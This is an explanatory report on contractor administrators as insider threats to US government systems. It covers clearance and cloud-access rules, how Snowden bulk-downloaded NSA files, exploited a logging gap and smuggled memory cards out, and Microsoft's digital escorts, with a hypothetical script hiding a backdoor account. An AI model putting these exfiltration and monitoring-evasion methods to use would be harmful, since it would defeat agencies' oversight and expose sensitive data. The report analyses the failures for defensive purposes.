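# Contractor administrators as insider threats to government systems and government AI

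## What is a contractor administrator, and why do governments rely on them?

A contractor administrator works for a private company and runs, configures or repairs a government computer system. The work is mostly routine, such as creating accounts, installing updates, changing firewall settings and reading logs to diagnose failures. It also gives these workers more technical control over the system than most of the officials who depend on it. Security specialists therefore consider them a possible source of *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access will use it, on purpose or unwittingly, to cause harm. The best-known cases and the rules described below come from the United States.

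### What an administrator can do

An engineer who patches a file server, the machine that stores an office's shared documents, needs *privileged access*, which means technical rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading other people's files, installing software or changing logs. An ordinary employee can open only some folders on the server, because the operating system checks each request against a list of permissions. The patch replaces parts of the operating system, so the engineer logs in with an account that can override that list. The engineer then stops the file-sharing service, installs the patch, restarts the machine and opens a few documents to check that they still load. The same rights would let the engineer read, change or delete any document on the server, and perhaps edit the *audit log*, the system's record of who did what and when.

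*Maintenance access* is privileged access that an organisation grants so that someone can update, repair or troubleshoot a system, on site or remotely. It differs from other privileged access only in its purpose. For example, an administrator can use the same command to back up a folder or to steal it.

Agencies and contractors can limit this power. If the agency encrypts its files and keeps the keys, an engineer who copies the disk can't read the data. But a computer has to decrypt data to work on it. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) rulebook for companies selling cloud services to the US military, notes that unencrypted data may be in the memory of a running machine. A company can also grant administrators their access rights only for one task or a short period. Even so, DISA concedes that cloud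 staff, who normally have no approval to see customers' data, can potentially access it through their duties.

Agencies do not always know who holds administrator rights. Jamison (2026) reported in *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies* that Department of Homeland Security auditors found 76,000 network users at Customs and Border Protection could reach a highly privileged service account (an account meant for programs, not people). Job titles are a poor guide to who has an administrator's power, and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, seems to have reached that conclusion about its cloud suppliers. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a commentary by the compliance firm InfusionPoints on the June 2026 edition of the DISA guide, every cloud employee with access to the information systems now counts as an administrator.

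### Three kinds of contractor

The people who do this work stand in quite different relations to the government they serve.

| | Staff placed inside an agency | A cloud company's engineers | A software or AI vendor's support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The company that holds the contract | The cloud company or its subcontractor | The vendor |
| Clearance | A government decision, for classified work | Government background checks that vary with the data | Often none in advance; an escort may stand in for it |
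| Daily supervision | Company managers formally, agency officials often in practice | The cloud company's managers | The vendor's managers, with agency staff overseeing the session |
| Dismissal | The company; the agency can withdraw access | The company; the agency can press it or leave | The vendor; the agency can end the session |

Edward Snowden, who copied classified files from the National Security Agency, belonged to the group in the first column. These staff use the agency's own networks and often, but not always, work in its offices. ISOO oversees the protection of classified information in industry. Its *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an industry representative's concern that embedded contractors increasingly use portable kits to reach the military's secret-level network from home.

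An agency has some control over a cloud company but very little over the company's individual engineers. The Defense Department can revoke its approval of a cloud service, but DISA calls that "an extreme measure" and says it will work with the company first. An official who distrusts one engineer among a cloud company's thousands of employees has to persuade the company to act.

Vendor support staff may need access only when something breaks. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced by Open Security Architecture, organisations can issue temporary credentials to manufacturers, vendors and consultants, who may need privileged access with little or no notice. These credentials can be valid for one use or a very short period. One company can fall into two categories at once. An AI developer's staff are vendor support when they troubleshoot a model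 on an agency's own machines, but they are in the position of cloud engineers when the agency reaches the model through the developer's servers.

### Why governments use them

Skilled people are scarce, and the government is slow to hire them. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it rebuilt a workforce it had cut the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A contractor that already employs cleared engineers can send one much sooner. Pay is another reason to use contractors, because the law caps civil-service salaries but not those at technology companies.

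The commercial cloud probably matters more by now. An agency that rents computing from a cloud company also relies on the company's engineers to run it, and cannot replace them with civil servants. This is true even for secret data. DISA expects the separate cloud that holds it to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial product, so the people who know it best work for the company. This dependence has also shaped the rules. Below the secret level, the Defense Department does not impose its own training standards on commercial cloud staff because, DISA says, it would be difficult to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains.

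It is hard to establish from public sources how many contractors hold clearances. US law requires an annual report to Congress that counts cleared employees and contractors at each level, but the newest public edition appears to be the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. In an older count described by ClearanceJobs (2011), the numbers of contractors and government employees with the highest clearances were nearly equal, which the site linked to the growth of contracting after the September 2001 attacks.

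GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, put the number of cleared contractor facilities at more than 12,500. This is the current official figure, but it is a poor guide to the number of administrators. Many people at those sites have clearances but no special computer rights, and many administrators look after unclassified systems and need no clearance.

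### The basic American rules

For classified work, both the company and the worker need clearance. GAO reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. DCSA decides whether a company is eligible, then reviews each site, generally every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out over 4,600 reviews and documented 815 security violations. Cleared companies must also run insider threat programmes. According to DCSA (2025), workers go through a background check, adjudication (the decision to grant or refuse clearance) and then continuous vetting.

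According to ISOO, the head of the Defense Department's hearings office told the advisory committee that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That rate must partly reflect who applies, since a company has little reason to put forward someone it expects to be refused. Contractors also have a right to due process before the government denies or revokes a clearance, so revoking one requires a legal proceeding, while access to a single system can be removed in minutes.

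Cloud services go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a service once so that each agency doesn't have to start its own assessment from scratch. New rules that took effect on 4 July 2026 replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026) and added a transitional Class A. A company in Class A has 12 months from its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026).

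FedRAMP now uses the term "certification" instead of "authorization" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that an authorization meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk. Each agency still has to decide for itself whether to use a service. Under FedRAMP's contract clauses, which DISA quotes, agencies also remain responsible for the background investigations of cloud staff or for accepting another agency's investigations.

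The Defense Department adds a scale of its own, the *impact levels*, which sort information by sensitivity:

- Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. Cloud staff of any nationality may work on it.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, meaning information that is not secret but that the law or government policy protects. Foreign persons may not have access; US citizens, nationals and "US persons" (a category that takes in permanent residents) may.
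- Level 5 covers information of the same sort that needs stronger protection, together with unclassified national security systems. The nationality rule is that of Level 4.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to secret, and only US citizens may have access.

Those limits come from the January 2025 edition of DISA's guide, which also required background checks of varying depth. InfusionPoints reports that the June 2026 edition requires at least a Tier 3 investigation, the kind that supports a secret clearance, for everyone with system access at Levels 4 to 6. Staff who have not yet had one do not necessarily lose access. The firm advises companies to record the gap and agree on interim arrangements with the responsible official.

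FedRAMP and the Defense Department both build on NIST's catalogue of security measures, which includes controls for maintenance. For remote maintenance, NIST expects an organisation to approve and monitor the session, use strong authentication, keep records and close the connection when the work ends. A good record includes the date, the work done, the names of those who did it and the name of any escort, according to the NIST text reproduced in grokify's *MA*.

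A separate control, MA-5, deals with the people. FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel* sets out its wording. An organisation must keep a list of authorised maintenance staff, check that anyone working unescorted has the right authorisation, and appoint technically competent people to supervise the rest. A stricter add-on covers technicians who lack clearance or are not US citizens, and it has two parts:

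1. Someone fully cleared and technically qualified must escort and supervise the technician throughout.
2. Before work starts, the organisation must wipe the system's temporary memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage, or use an alternative safeguard where that is impossible.

The second part means that a technician who escapes the escort's attention finds nothing to steal. FedRAMP's Class C requires only the first. That is understandable, because a cloud service with many customers cannot easily disconnect its disks for every repair, but it makes security depend almost entirely on the escort. The escort's skill is therefore critical, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* gives a version of NIST's guidance that ties the supervisor's competence to the maintenance being done. ProPublica revealed that Microsoft extended the idea to remote work with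 "digital escorts", cleared US workers who entered commands supplied by engineers abroad.

### Malicious, deceived and directed insiders

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. It separates unintentional threats, which arise from negligence or accidents, from intentional ones, and adds categories for insiders who collude with outsiders and for "third parties" such as contractors. The third-party category is based on a person's employer rather than their intent, so it overlaps with the others. For contractor administrators, a simpler division by intent is more useful.

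A *malicious* insider chooses to misuse access for their own reasons. CISA mentions personal gain and grievance, but the term also covers somebody who leaks documents on principle, and it implies no judgment of the motive. A *deceived* insider does harm without knowing it, for instance by installing a doctored update that looks genuine. A *directed* insider knowingly acts for somebody else, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, for money, from conviction or under threat. Recruitment can begin innocuously. Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, warns that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, job offers and professional contacts to pursue sensitive information.

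Defences that work against one kind of insider may do nothing about another. A background check might catch a malicious insider whose past contains some sign of trouble, but a deceived insider can pass every check because nothing is wrong with the person. Review by a second person who understands the command helps in that case. A directed insider may have been loyal on the day of the check and come under pressure years later, which is one argument for continuous vetting.

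### Altering, copying and operating

Whatever their intent, an administrator can alter, copy from or operate a system. *Altering* means changing or deleting its software, settings, data or logs. *Copying* means taking data or software away, which may leave the original unchanged. *Operating* means making the system do its ordinary work without proper authority, such as sending an order from a commander's account. Copying is usually the main worry on a file server, but operating a system that pays benefits or controls equipment may do more damage than reading anything on it.

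Administrators can do the same things to government AI, but the targets differ. *Model weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so copying the weights means taking the model. A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's request. An administrator who can edit it may be able to change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. An *approval gate* is a rule, enforced by software or procedure, that one or more people must authorise a consequential command before it runs. It guards against unauthorised operation as long as the person issuing the command cannot also change the gate.

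## How did Edward Snowden copy so many files?

Edward Snowden spent about ten months copying classified files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which the committee adopted in September and released in December with heavy redactions. The review is hostile to Snowden and is a weak source on his character, but its description of the copying draws largely on the NSA's forensic work, and Snowden's memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), confirms much of it.

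### Dell first, then Booz Allen

The House Intelligence Committee dates the start of Snowden's mass downloading to 12 July 2012, when he was an administrator on Dell's payroll. He joined the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton more than eight months later. Intelligence officials called him a systems administrator, but the South China Morning Post's *Edward Snowden's bland job title hid his real power* pointed out that his last post was "infrastructure analyst". The common account merges the two jobs, saying that he took the files using his rights as a systems administrator at Booz Allen.

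| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Snowden moves from the CIA to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell buys later that year |
| March 2012 | He goes to Hawaii as a Dell systems administrator at an NSA site |
| June 2012 | A patch he installs crashes servers that support several NSA sites |
| 12 July 2012 | The mass downloading begins |
| Late August 2012 | He requests the workstation he will use to take files out |
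| December 2012 to January 2013 | He contacts the journalist Glenn Greenwald, then the filmmaker Laura Poitras |
| Late March 2013 | He starts as an analyst for Booz Allen |
| 19 May 2013 | He flies to Hong Kong |
| 5 June 2013 | Booz Allen reports him to NSA security; the *Guardian* publishes its first story |
| 23 June 2013 | He flies to Moscow |

Snowden worked for Dell in an underground building that most of the NSA's Hawaii staff had left for a new one. His job included moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers, which run Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. A post on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), notes that he was the only employee of the site's Office of Information Sharing. Managers therefore had nobody in the same job to compare him with.

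### Collecting the files

Snowden began with two ordinary download tools, wget and DownThemAll, which fetch long lists of files without a click for each one. Administrators had them on the classified network because they work well over slow or unstable connections. Snowden gave the tools lists of internal web addresses, and where pages had consecutive numbers, he wrote short scripts to generate the lists. According to the committee, none of his methods took advanced computer skills. He collected everything the tools could reach on the NSA's internal network and on a top-secret network shared by the intelligence agencies, whether or not it related to privacy.

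Most of the copying did not depend on an administrator's rights. Officials told NPR, in *Officials* (2013), that the leaked documents had been in a file-sharing area open to anyone with the right top-secret clearance. The intelligence agencies had encouraged such sharing because they had failed to pool what they knew before the September 2001 attacks. SBS's *Comment* argues that Snowden's clearance, not his job as an administrator, let him steal so many secrets. That is probably right about most of the files, but the job gave him the tools and an excuse for moving documents in bulk, and it let him into places that his clearance alone did not.

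Snowden's clearest misuse of his administrator privileges was to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people involved in hiring for a job he had applied for, and he searched those for personnel files and records of the decision. The number of employees whose drives he searched remains secret.

Snowden also used other people's credentials. According to an NSA memo to Congress (2014), a civilian employee typed a password at Snowden's terminal at his request, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* (2014) reports that the employee had admitted to the FBI that he used his digital certificate to show Snowden material Snowden was not authorised to see. The employee was a deceived insider, although he knew he was breaking a rule. He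 lost his clearance and resigned.

How often this happened is in dispute. An unnamed source told Reuters that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to hand over their logins. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) reported that he denied stealing passwords or tricking anyone. The committee wrote "several", which contradicts his denial but does not support Reuters' figure. Snowden's memoir does not address the accusation, according to the Electrospaces review.

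In his memoir, Snowden says his boss approved a system that collected documents, a claim missing from the public part of the committee's account. He writes that he started by hoarding the internal bulletin boards on which NSA sites posted news. When somebody complained that he was over his storage quota, he offered to share the collection with colleagues, which he calls "the perfect cover". His boss then approved an automated version named Heartbeat, which pulled whole documents from the networks of the NSA, CIA and FBI so that Hawaii would still have them if its cable to headquarters failed. Snowden says nearly everything he gave to journalists came through Heartbeat. If that is true, a manager had authorised the collecting, though not what Snowden did with the results. Redactions follow the committee's description of the download tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee examined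 this claim.

### Getting them out of the building

Snowden first saved the files to his own network drive. He then needed a machine from which he could move them to something portable.

The NSA's Hawaii site was replacing desktop computers with "thin clients", terminals that only display a desktop running on a central server. To save money, it also used a hybrid called "thin-on-thick", an ordinary desktop computer set up to behave like a thin client. Snowden asked for one in late August 2012 and needed no special approval, because they were common there. He knew that the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktops connected to its network, but the hybrid left a gap in the monitoring, and he used it. The details are still secret, but the committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about the gap.

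In the memoir, Snowden describes using an old Dell computer, probably the same machine, "under the guise of compatibility testing". He sorted the files on it and copied them to tiny memory cards, each of which could take eight hours to fill. He says he carried the cards past the guards in a sock, in a pocket and in his cheek.

Snowden's job at Booz Allen gave him access to more files. He analysed foreign hackers and networks for the NSA's cyber defence centre, and later said he took the post partly to see lists of machines the NSA had hacked. Through the job, he also obtained about 160,000 intercepted emails and instant messages, which the *Washington Post* analysed in 2014.

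But his new desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, so he drove twenty minutes back to the old building after hours and took the files out from there, though his new job gave him no reason to visit. Evidently nobody had cut off his access to the old workstation when he left Dell, and nobody seems to have asked why a Booz Allen analyst was using it in the evening. These visits were his most visible departure from his duties, and comparing door records with job assignments might have caught them.

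### Why nothing stopped him

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off because moving large amounts of data between servers was his normal work. In 2012 a fellow administrator saw that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter apparently ended there. Supervisors had also seen him moving documents, but "his job was to do what he did," an official told NPR.

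Investigators quoted in The Durango Herald in 2014 thought the NSA should have detected the copying easily. They could not explain why automated download software on a highly classified system had raised no suspicion. The committee later found that the tools were there for legitimate use, which largely explains why.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, credited Snowden with skill at "staying below the radar", according to the Associated Press' *NSA* (2014). That seems generous given how simple the methods were. Clapper also acknowledged that security was weaker in Hawaii than at the NSA's Maryland headquarters. Some NSA computers still had USB ports that accepted thumb drives. Snowden recalls in his memoir that staff at the CIA's Geneva station encrypted their hard drives and locked them in a safe every night, while the NSA "hardly bothered to encrypt anything".

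The committee thought three fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took:

- automatic detection of malicious use of tools such as wget
- disabled ports for removable media on the computers of staff who had no need of them
- a second person's involvement in every transfer to such media

Detection looks like the weakest of these safeguards. An alarm would have led somebody to ask Snowden what he was doing, and he already had an answer that satisfied people. Disabled ports and a two-person rule (which the NSA adopted after the leaks) would have worked without anyone having to guess his intentions.

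### The patch that took sites offline

About three weeks before the mass downloading began, Snowden installed a patch on a group of classified servers that supported NSA field sites. The patch was meant to close a security hole, but the servers crashed and several sites lost network access. A senior technical support manager, a government employee, emailed a number of administrators to ask who had done it and sarcastically chided the culprit for not testing the patch first.

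Nobody has suggested that Snowden did this on purpose, but it shows that the access he used to copy files also let him alter systems, and that one contractor could disable several sites by mistake. Apparently no one else had to test or approve the change. The manager's email also suggests that the NSA had no quick way to see who had made it. An administrator who wanted to cause damage could have chosen a more disruptive patch and installed it at a worse time.

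The committee was more interested in the quarrel that followed. Snowden replied to everyone on the email, copied in an executive several levels up, and accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing". The NSA official who managed the contract told him that no contractor could ever point fingers at a government manager. He apologised the following Monday, and the manager accepted. The mass downloading started two and a half weeks after that. The committee cites this timing as a sign that resentment drove the downloading, which is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence of a motive.

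The Washington Times (2016) quotes Snowden as saying he was reprimanded for reporting that updates were taking field sites offline. His account does not mention that, according to the committee, he had installed the update himself.

### What the background checks missed

Snowden had been a difficult employee at the CIA. One supervisor recorded six counselling sessions in about seven months. In 2008 he travelled home from his overseas post against orders, and his supervisors recommended that he not go back.

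The NSA did not learn of the CIA's concerns about Snowden when it took him on. On 31 March 2009, its security staff looked him up in Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share, and found nothing against him. They approved his access a week later. An adverse entry appeared after that check, but the database did not alert the NSA. Officials have since repaired the alerting function. The entry's content is secret, but according to *Working Thread*, on the national-security blog emptywheel, it does not look very serious.

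When Dell tried to move Snowden to a CIA contract in September 2010, the agency refused him access to its information because of the entry. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a role that needed no clearance. In early 2012 he returned to the NSA as an administrator, on a network that let him download other agencies' classified pages.

A routine reinvestigation in between should have caught the problem. A private company, U.S. Information Services, carried it out for the government's personnel office and finished in May 2011 with no adverse findings. Counterintelligence officials who reviewed the file in 2013 called it incomplete. The investigators had never verified Snowden's CIA employment, spoken to his supervisors there, or independently checked a past security violation he had reported. They had also found no character references beyond the two he supplied, his mother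 and his girlfriend. A polygraph test before he went to Hawaii was inconclusive, but he passed a second one.

Better vetting might not have changed much. The committee is unsure whether the NSA would have treated Snowden differently if it had seen the entry. His CIA file described someone who argued with managers and ignored the chain of command, which is true of many people who never leak anything.

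### How far to trust the House review

The committee called its work a review rather than an investigation because it did not want to disturb a possible prosecution. It did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department considered a possible trial witness. Instead of interviewing his NSA co-workers and supervisors, it spoke to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with them. Emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI’s Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* objects that the committee spent two years on the subject without speaking to one direct witness.

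This matters most for the passages about Snowden's opinions and personality. For example, the story that he had met Chinese hackers at a conference comes from an NSA lawyer relaying what one colleague remembered. The account of the copying is better supported, because the committee could use a 2014 NSA paper that reconstructed his methods from forensic evidence. It is still the agency's account of its own failure, and critics can't check the redacted parts.

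Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the files, attacked the committee's September summary in the Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He disclosed his role and a forthcoming book. Gellman said four of the summary's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty were false. Maryland records showed that Snowden had passed his high-school equivalency exam, and Army papers gave the reason for his discharge as stress fractures, not the shin splints the committee cited. Gellman also denied that Snowden had doctored his CIA performance review, saying that Snowden had permission to demonstrate a security flaw and did so by changing how the page looked.

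The full text, released in December, partly supports Gellman. It describes a change of font in the performance-review software and mentions the diploma claim in a footnote. The Intercept also noted that the longer version contained evidence against the summary. None of these errors concerns the copying, but they are a good reason not to rely on the committee's account of Snowden's motives.

The government estimated that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of them. The estimate may be too high. Gellman quotes Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA director at the time of the leaks, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded.

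There is some doubt about whether the downloads that began on 12 July 2012 were the start of the theft. Snowden has said that they were part of transferring documents for work, according to emptywheel. He had earlier named Clapper's misleading testimony to Congress in March 2013 as his breaking point, but his plan can't have started then, since he had written to Greenwald the previous December and the memoir suggests that he was preparing to leak by August 2012. It may be impossible to establish his purpose in July, because NSA records can show that he copied the files, but an authorised transfer would have looked the same as the first step of a theft.

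### Could a contractor have complained?

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, none of whom acted. He also said that US whistleblower law did not protect him because he worked for a private company.

The committee found no evidence that he had complained about the legality or morality of surveillance. The NSA released a single email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders ranked equally with statutes. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns*, which draws on more than 800 pages of NSA documents, showed that he had also gone to a compliance trainer's desk to complain of trick questions in a test on surveillance law. The trainer dated this to April 2013, but the committee dates it to June 2012. Some colleagues remembered discussing the Constitution and internet privacy with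 him. The NSA counted only worries about its programmes as "concerns", and its officials privately admitted that they could not be certain they had found everything.

So the agency told the public less than it knew. But the documents contain nothing close to ten reports of unlawful surveillance, and Snowden sent the April email four months after he first contacted Greenwald.

Whether a complaint would have been safe is a separate question. The committee relies on three rules:

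- The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets contractors take classified complaints to the congressional intelligence committees. The committee acknowledges that it does not explicitly forbid reprisals.
- A Defense Department regulation told contractors to report questionable intelligence activities and told senior officials to make sure that nobody suffered for it.
- A law on defence contractors barred reprisals against those who properly reported violations of law related to a contract. Snowden's objections had nothing to do with a contract.

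Gellman replies that the *Washington Post* examined the claim that Snowden could have relied on such protections and found it largely incorrect. Emptywheel cites the policy analyst Patrick Eddington, who says that in 2012 the same House committee killed an attempt to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors.

The committee is right that Snowden had a lawful way to reach Congress, but its claim that he would have been safe is much weaker. The committee's best argument is the regulation, but that was an internal rule of the department he would have been accusing. The contractor law also did not yet cover subcontractors, and Dell was a subcontractor on the NSA contract. Amendments that took effect in July 2013, a month after the first stories appeared, added subcontractors but expressly excluded anyone working for an intelligence agency. Most of these protections were for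 people reporting a breach of the rules, while Snowden objected to surveillance on policy and constitutional grounds. He had also already received a reprimand for criticising a government manager over a software patch.

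## How did Microsoft's digital escorts work, and what could they not check?

Microsoft maintained the Defense Department's cloud with the help of engineers abroad, often in China, who knew how to repair the system but could not log in to it. They worked through "digital escorts" in the United States, who could log in but often did not understand the repairs. Edward Snowden, by contrast, had access to the NSA's files and knew how to copy them, so he needed little help from anyone else. Microsoft's arrangement ran for nearly a decade before ProPublica revealed it on 15 July 2025, and most of what the public knows about it comes from that investigation and its follow-ups.

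### One escorted session

According to ProPublica, a session went like this:

1. A cloud service needs a repair or an update, and a Microsoft engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Teams, Microsoft's conferencing program. The engineer might briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall, fixing a bug or reading logs to find a fault.
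4. The engineer sends computer commands, and the escort pastes them into the federal cloud with little inspection.

The cloud runs each command with the escort's rights. It checks only whether the escort's account is allowed to run the command, not who wrote it. The engineer therefore effectively had privileged access through the escort.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, gave ProPublica the example of a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious. Escorts, he wrote, "would have no idea". The ending ".sh" usually marks a shell script, a text file of commands that the computer runs in order. Whoever writes the script chooses its name, which has no effect on what the commands do.

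Suppose the file has forty lines. Thirty-nine restart stalled servers, as the engineer promised, and one creates an extra administrator account with a password only the engineer knows. An escort who could read the script might have asked why a repair needed a new account, but one who couldn't read it would be able to confirm only that the servers were working again.

Better-qualified escorts would have lowered the risk but not removed it, because experts can miss things too. A script can download and run a second program whose contents don't appear in the script, and updates often arrive as compiled software, which is very hard for people to read.

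An escort who pasted in such a script would be a deceived insider, and the engineer might be a directed one. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that China's intelligence services could place one of their own people in such an engineering job or question someone who already had one. He thought any Chinese citizen would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security forces.

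### Hired for their clearances

Microsoft found its escorts through other companies, starting with contacts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin around 2016 and later using staffing firms, including Insight Global. The main requirement in Insight Global's January 2025 advertisement for an escort was a valid secret clearance, while specific technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

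Escorts earned $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* (2026), or roughly $37,000 to $58,000 a year for full-time work. Most of the more than 100 escorts the reporters found on LinkedIn had recently left the military. They were easy to place because they already had clearances.

An Insight Global escort told ProPublica anonymously that the firm's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers and developers in China. The work varied so widely that escorts could not learn enough on the job to judge it. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said. Insight Global replied that it assesses candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trains those it hires, and that a clearance is only "one piece of the puzzle".

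Erickson defended the escorts as "somewhat technically proficient" and said their main job was to stop engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, whether by accident or on purpose. A former soldier with some training can do that, since noticing a personnel file on a shared screen takes no programming skill, but judging a command is much harder. NIST's escort rule calls for both technical skill and clearance, and Microsoft seems to have hired mostly for clearance.

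### Why Microsoft chose escorts

The Defense Department bars foreign persons from the sensitive unclassified data in its cloud, but Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Defence officials asked who would be "behind the curtain" and suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft programme manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this was a nonstarter because the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

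Crowley also argued to FedRAMP's leaders that the government should not treat the cloud differently from other products it buys. He asked an official there whether only US citizens had worked on a product from another government supplier, and the official could not say for certain.

Much commercial software does have foreign authors, but a supplier normally tests a product before releasing it, and many customers receive the same version. An escorted command ran at once on a live US military system, and its author could tailor it to that system.

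The cost argument looks weaker now. Google told ProPublica in July 2025 that its public-sector business had no digital escort programme and that its sensitive systems were supported by staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. Amazon and Oracle said they used no support staff in China for federal customers. These are the companies' own accounts, but if Google's is accurate, at least one large competitor could afford to support sensitive systems without escorts by 2025.

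Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the escort concept, told ProPublica that it also let the company "go to market faster". In June 2016 Microsoft announced that it had FedRAMP's authorization to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and it began using escorts at about the same time. It later won federal cloud business worth billions of dollars.

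### The data within reach

At the Defense Department, the escorted engineers worked on systems holding Level 4 and Level 5 data, which includes material that directly supports military operations. The government says that losing control of data in the equivalent civilian category could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. DISA said the department used escorts only in "select unclassified environments", and there is no public evidence that the engineers worked on the separate cloud for secret data.

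A week after its first story, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which civilian departments use for sensitive but unclassified work. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used the cloud to support criminal and civil investigations and litigation.

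FedRAMP had approved this cloud for "moderate" information, the loss of which would do serious but not catastrophic harm. That rating may understate the information's value to a spy. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the NSA, said a foreign service could use what it learned there to "swim upstream" to more sensitive systems. Antitrust files could also be worth stealing for their own sake if a foreign company was under investigation.

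Microsoft confirmed the arrangement. It had just taken steps for the Defense Department and said it was taking "similar steps" for these customers, but it would not say what they were.

### Who objected

A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica they had opposed using escorts before the company adopted the idea. The former employee said Crowley and Tom Keane, the executive in charge of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not comment. A project manager at Lockheed Martin warned Microsoft that the low pay would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the work. The anonymous Insight Global escort raised the knowledge gap with Microsoft several times over the years, most recently in April 2025. Microsoft repeatedly thanked the escort, and the escort continued to paste commands.

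The government was also warned. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a software developer who had briefly worked for Insight Global, contacted a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, along with three other people connected to the firm. The office closed the case that August, saying that the matter was for DISA's management and that it had passed the information on. ProPublica found no proof of Schiller's belief that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government, but his description of the escorts' work was accurate.

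### What the government knew

About eleven months after the inspector general closed that case, a DISA spokesman asked more than three dozen people at the agency about digital escorts. He reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer in the Biden administration, told ProPublica that he "probably should have known". Other former officials had not heard of escorts either.

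Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, and it pointed the reporters to its System Security Plan, the document in which a cloud company explains how it will meet the department's requirements. The reporters suggested that DISA search the plan for the word "escort". A few days later, the agency acknowledged the practice.

ProPublica then obtained the plan that Microsoft had submitted on 28 February 2025. The 125-page document describes escorts about two-thirds of the way through, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access". Under the plan, a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed to get into Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for government customers. The plan did not mention that these personnel included foreigners working abroad, some of them in China, or that the escorts might be a staffing company's employees. Microsoft has said that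 its plans had used similar wording for years.

Microsoft disclosed that it used escorts, but its wording gave officials little reason to worry. "Non-screened" could also describe a new American employee waiting for a background check. Sherman blamed the failure partly on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". But the question was an obvious one, because the department's own rules depend on nationality and its officials had asked Crowley about it years earlier. The department seems to have lost track of the answer between those conversations and 2025.

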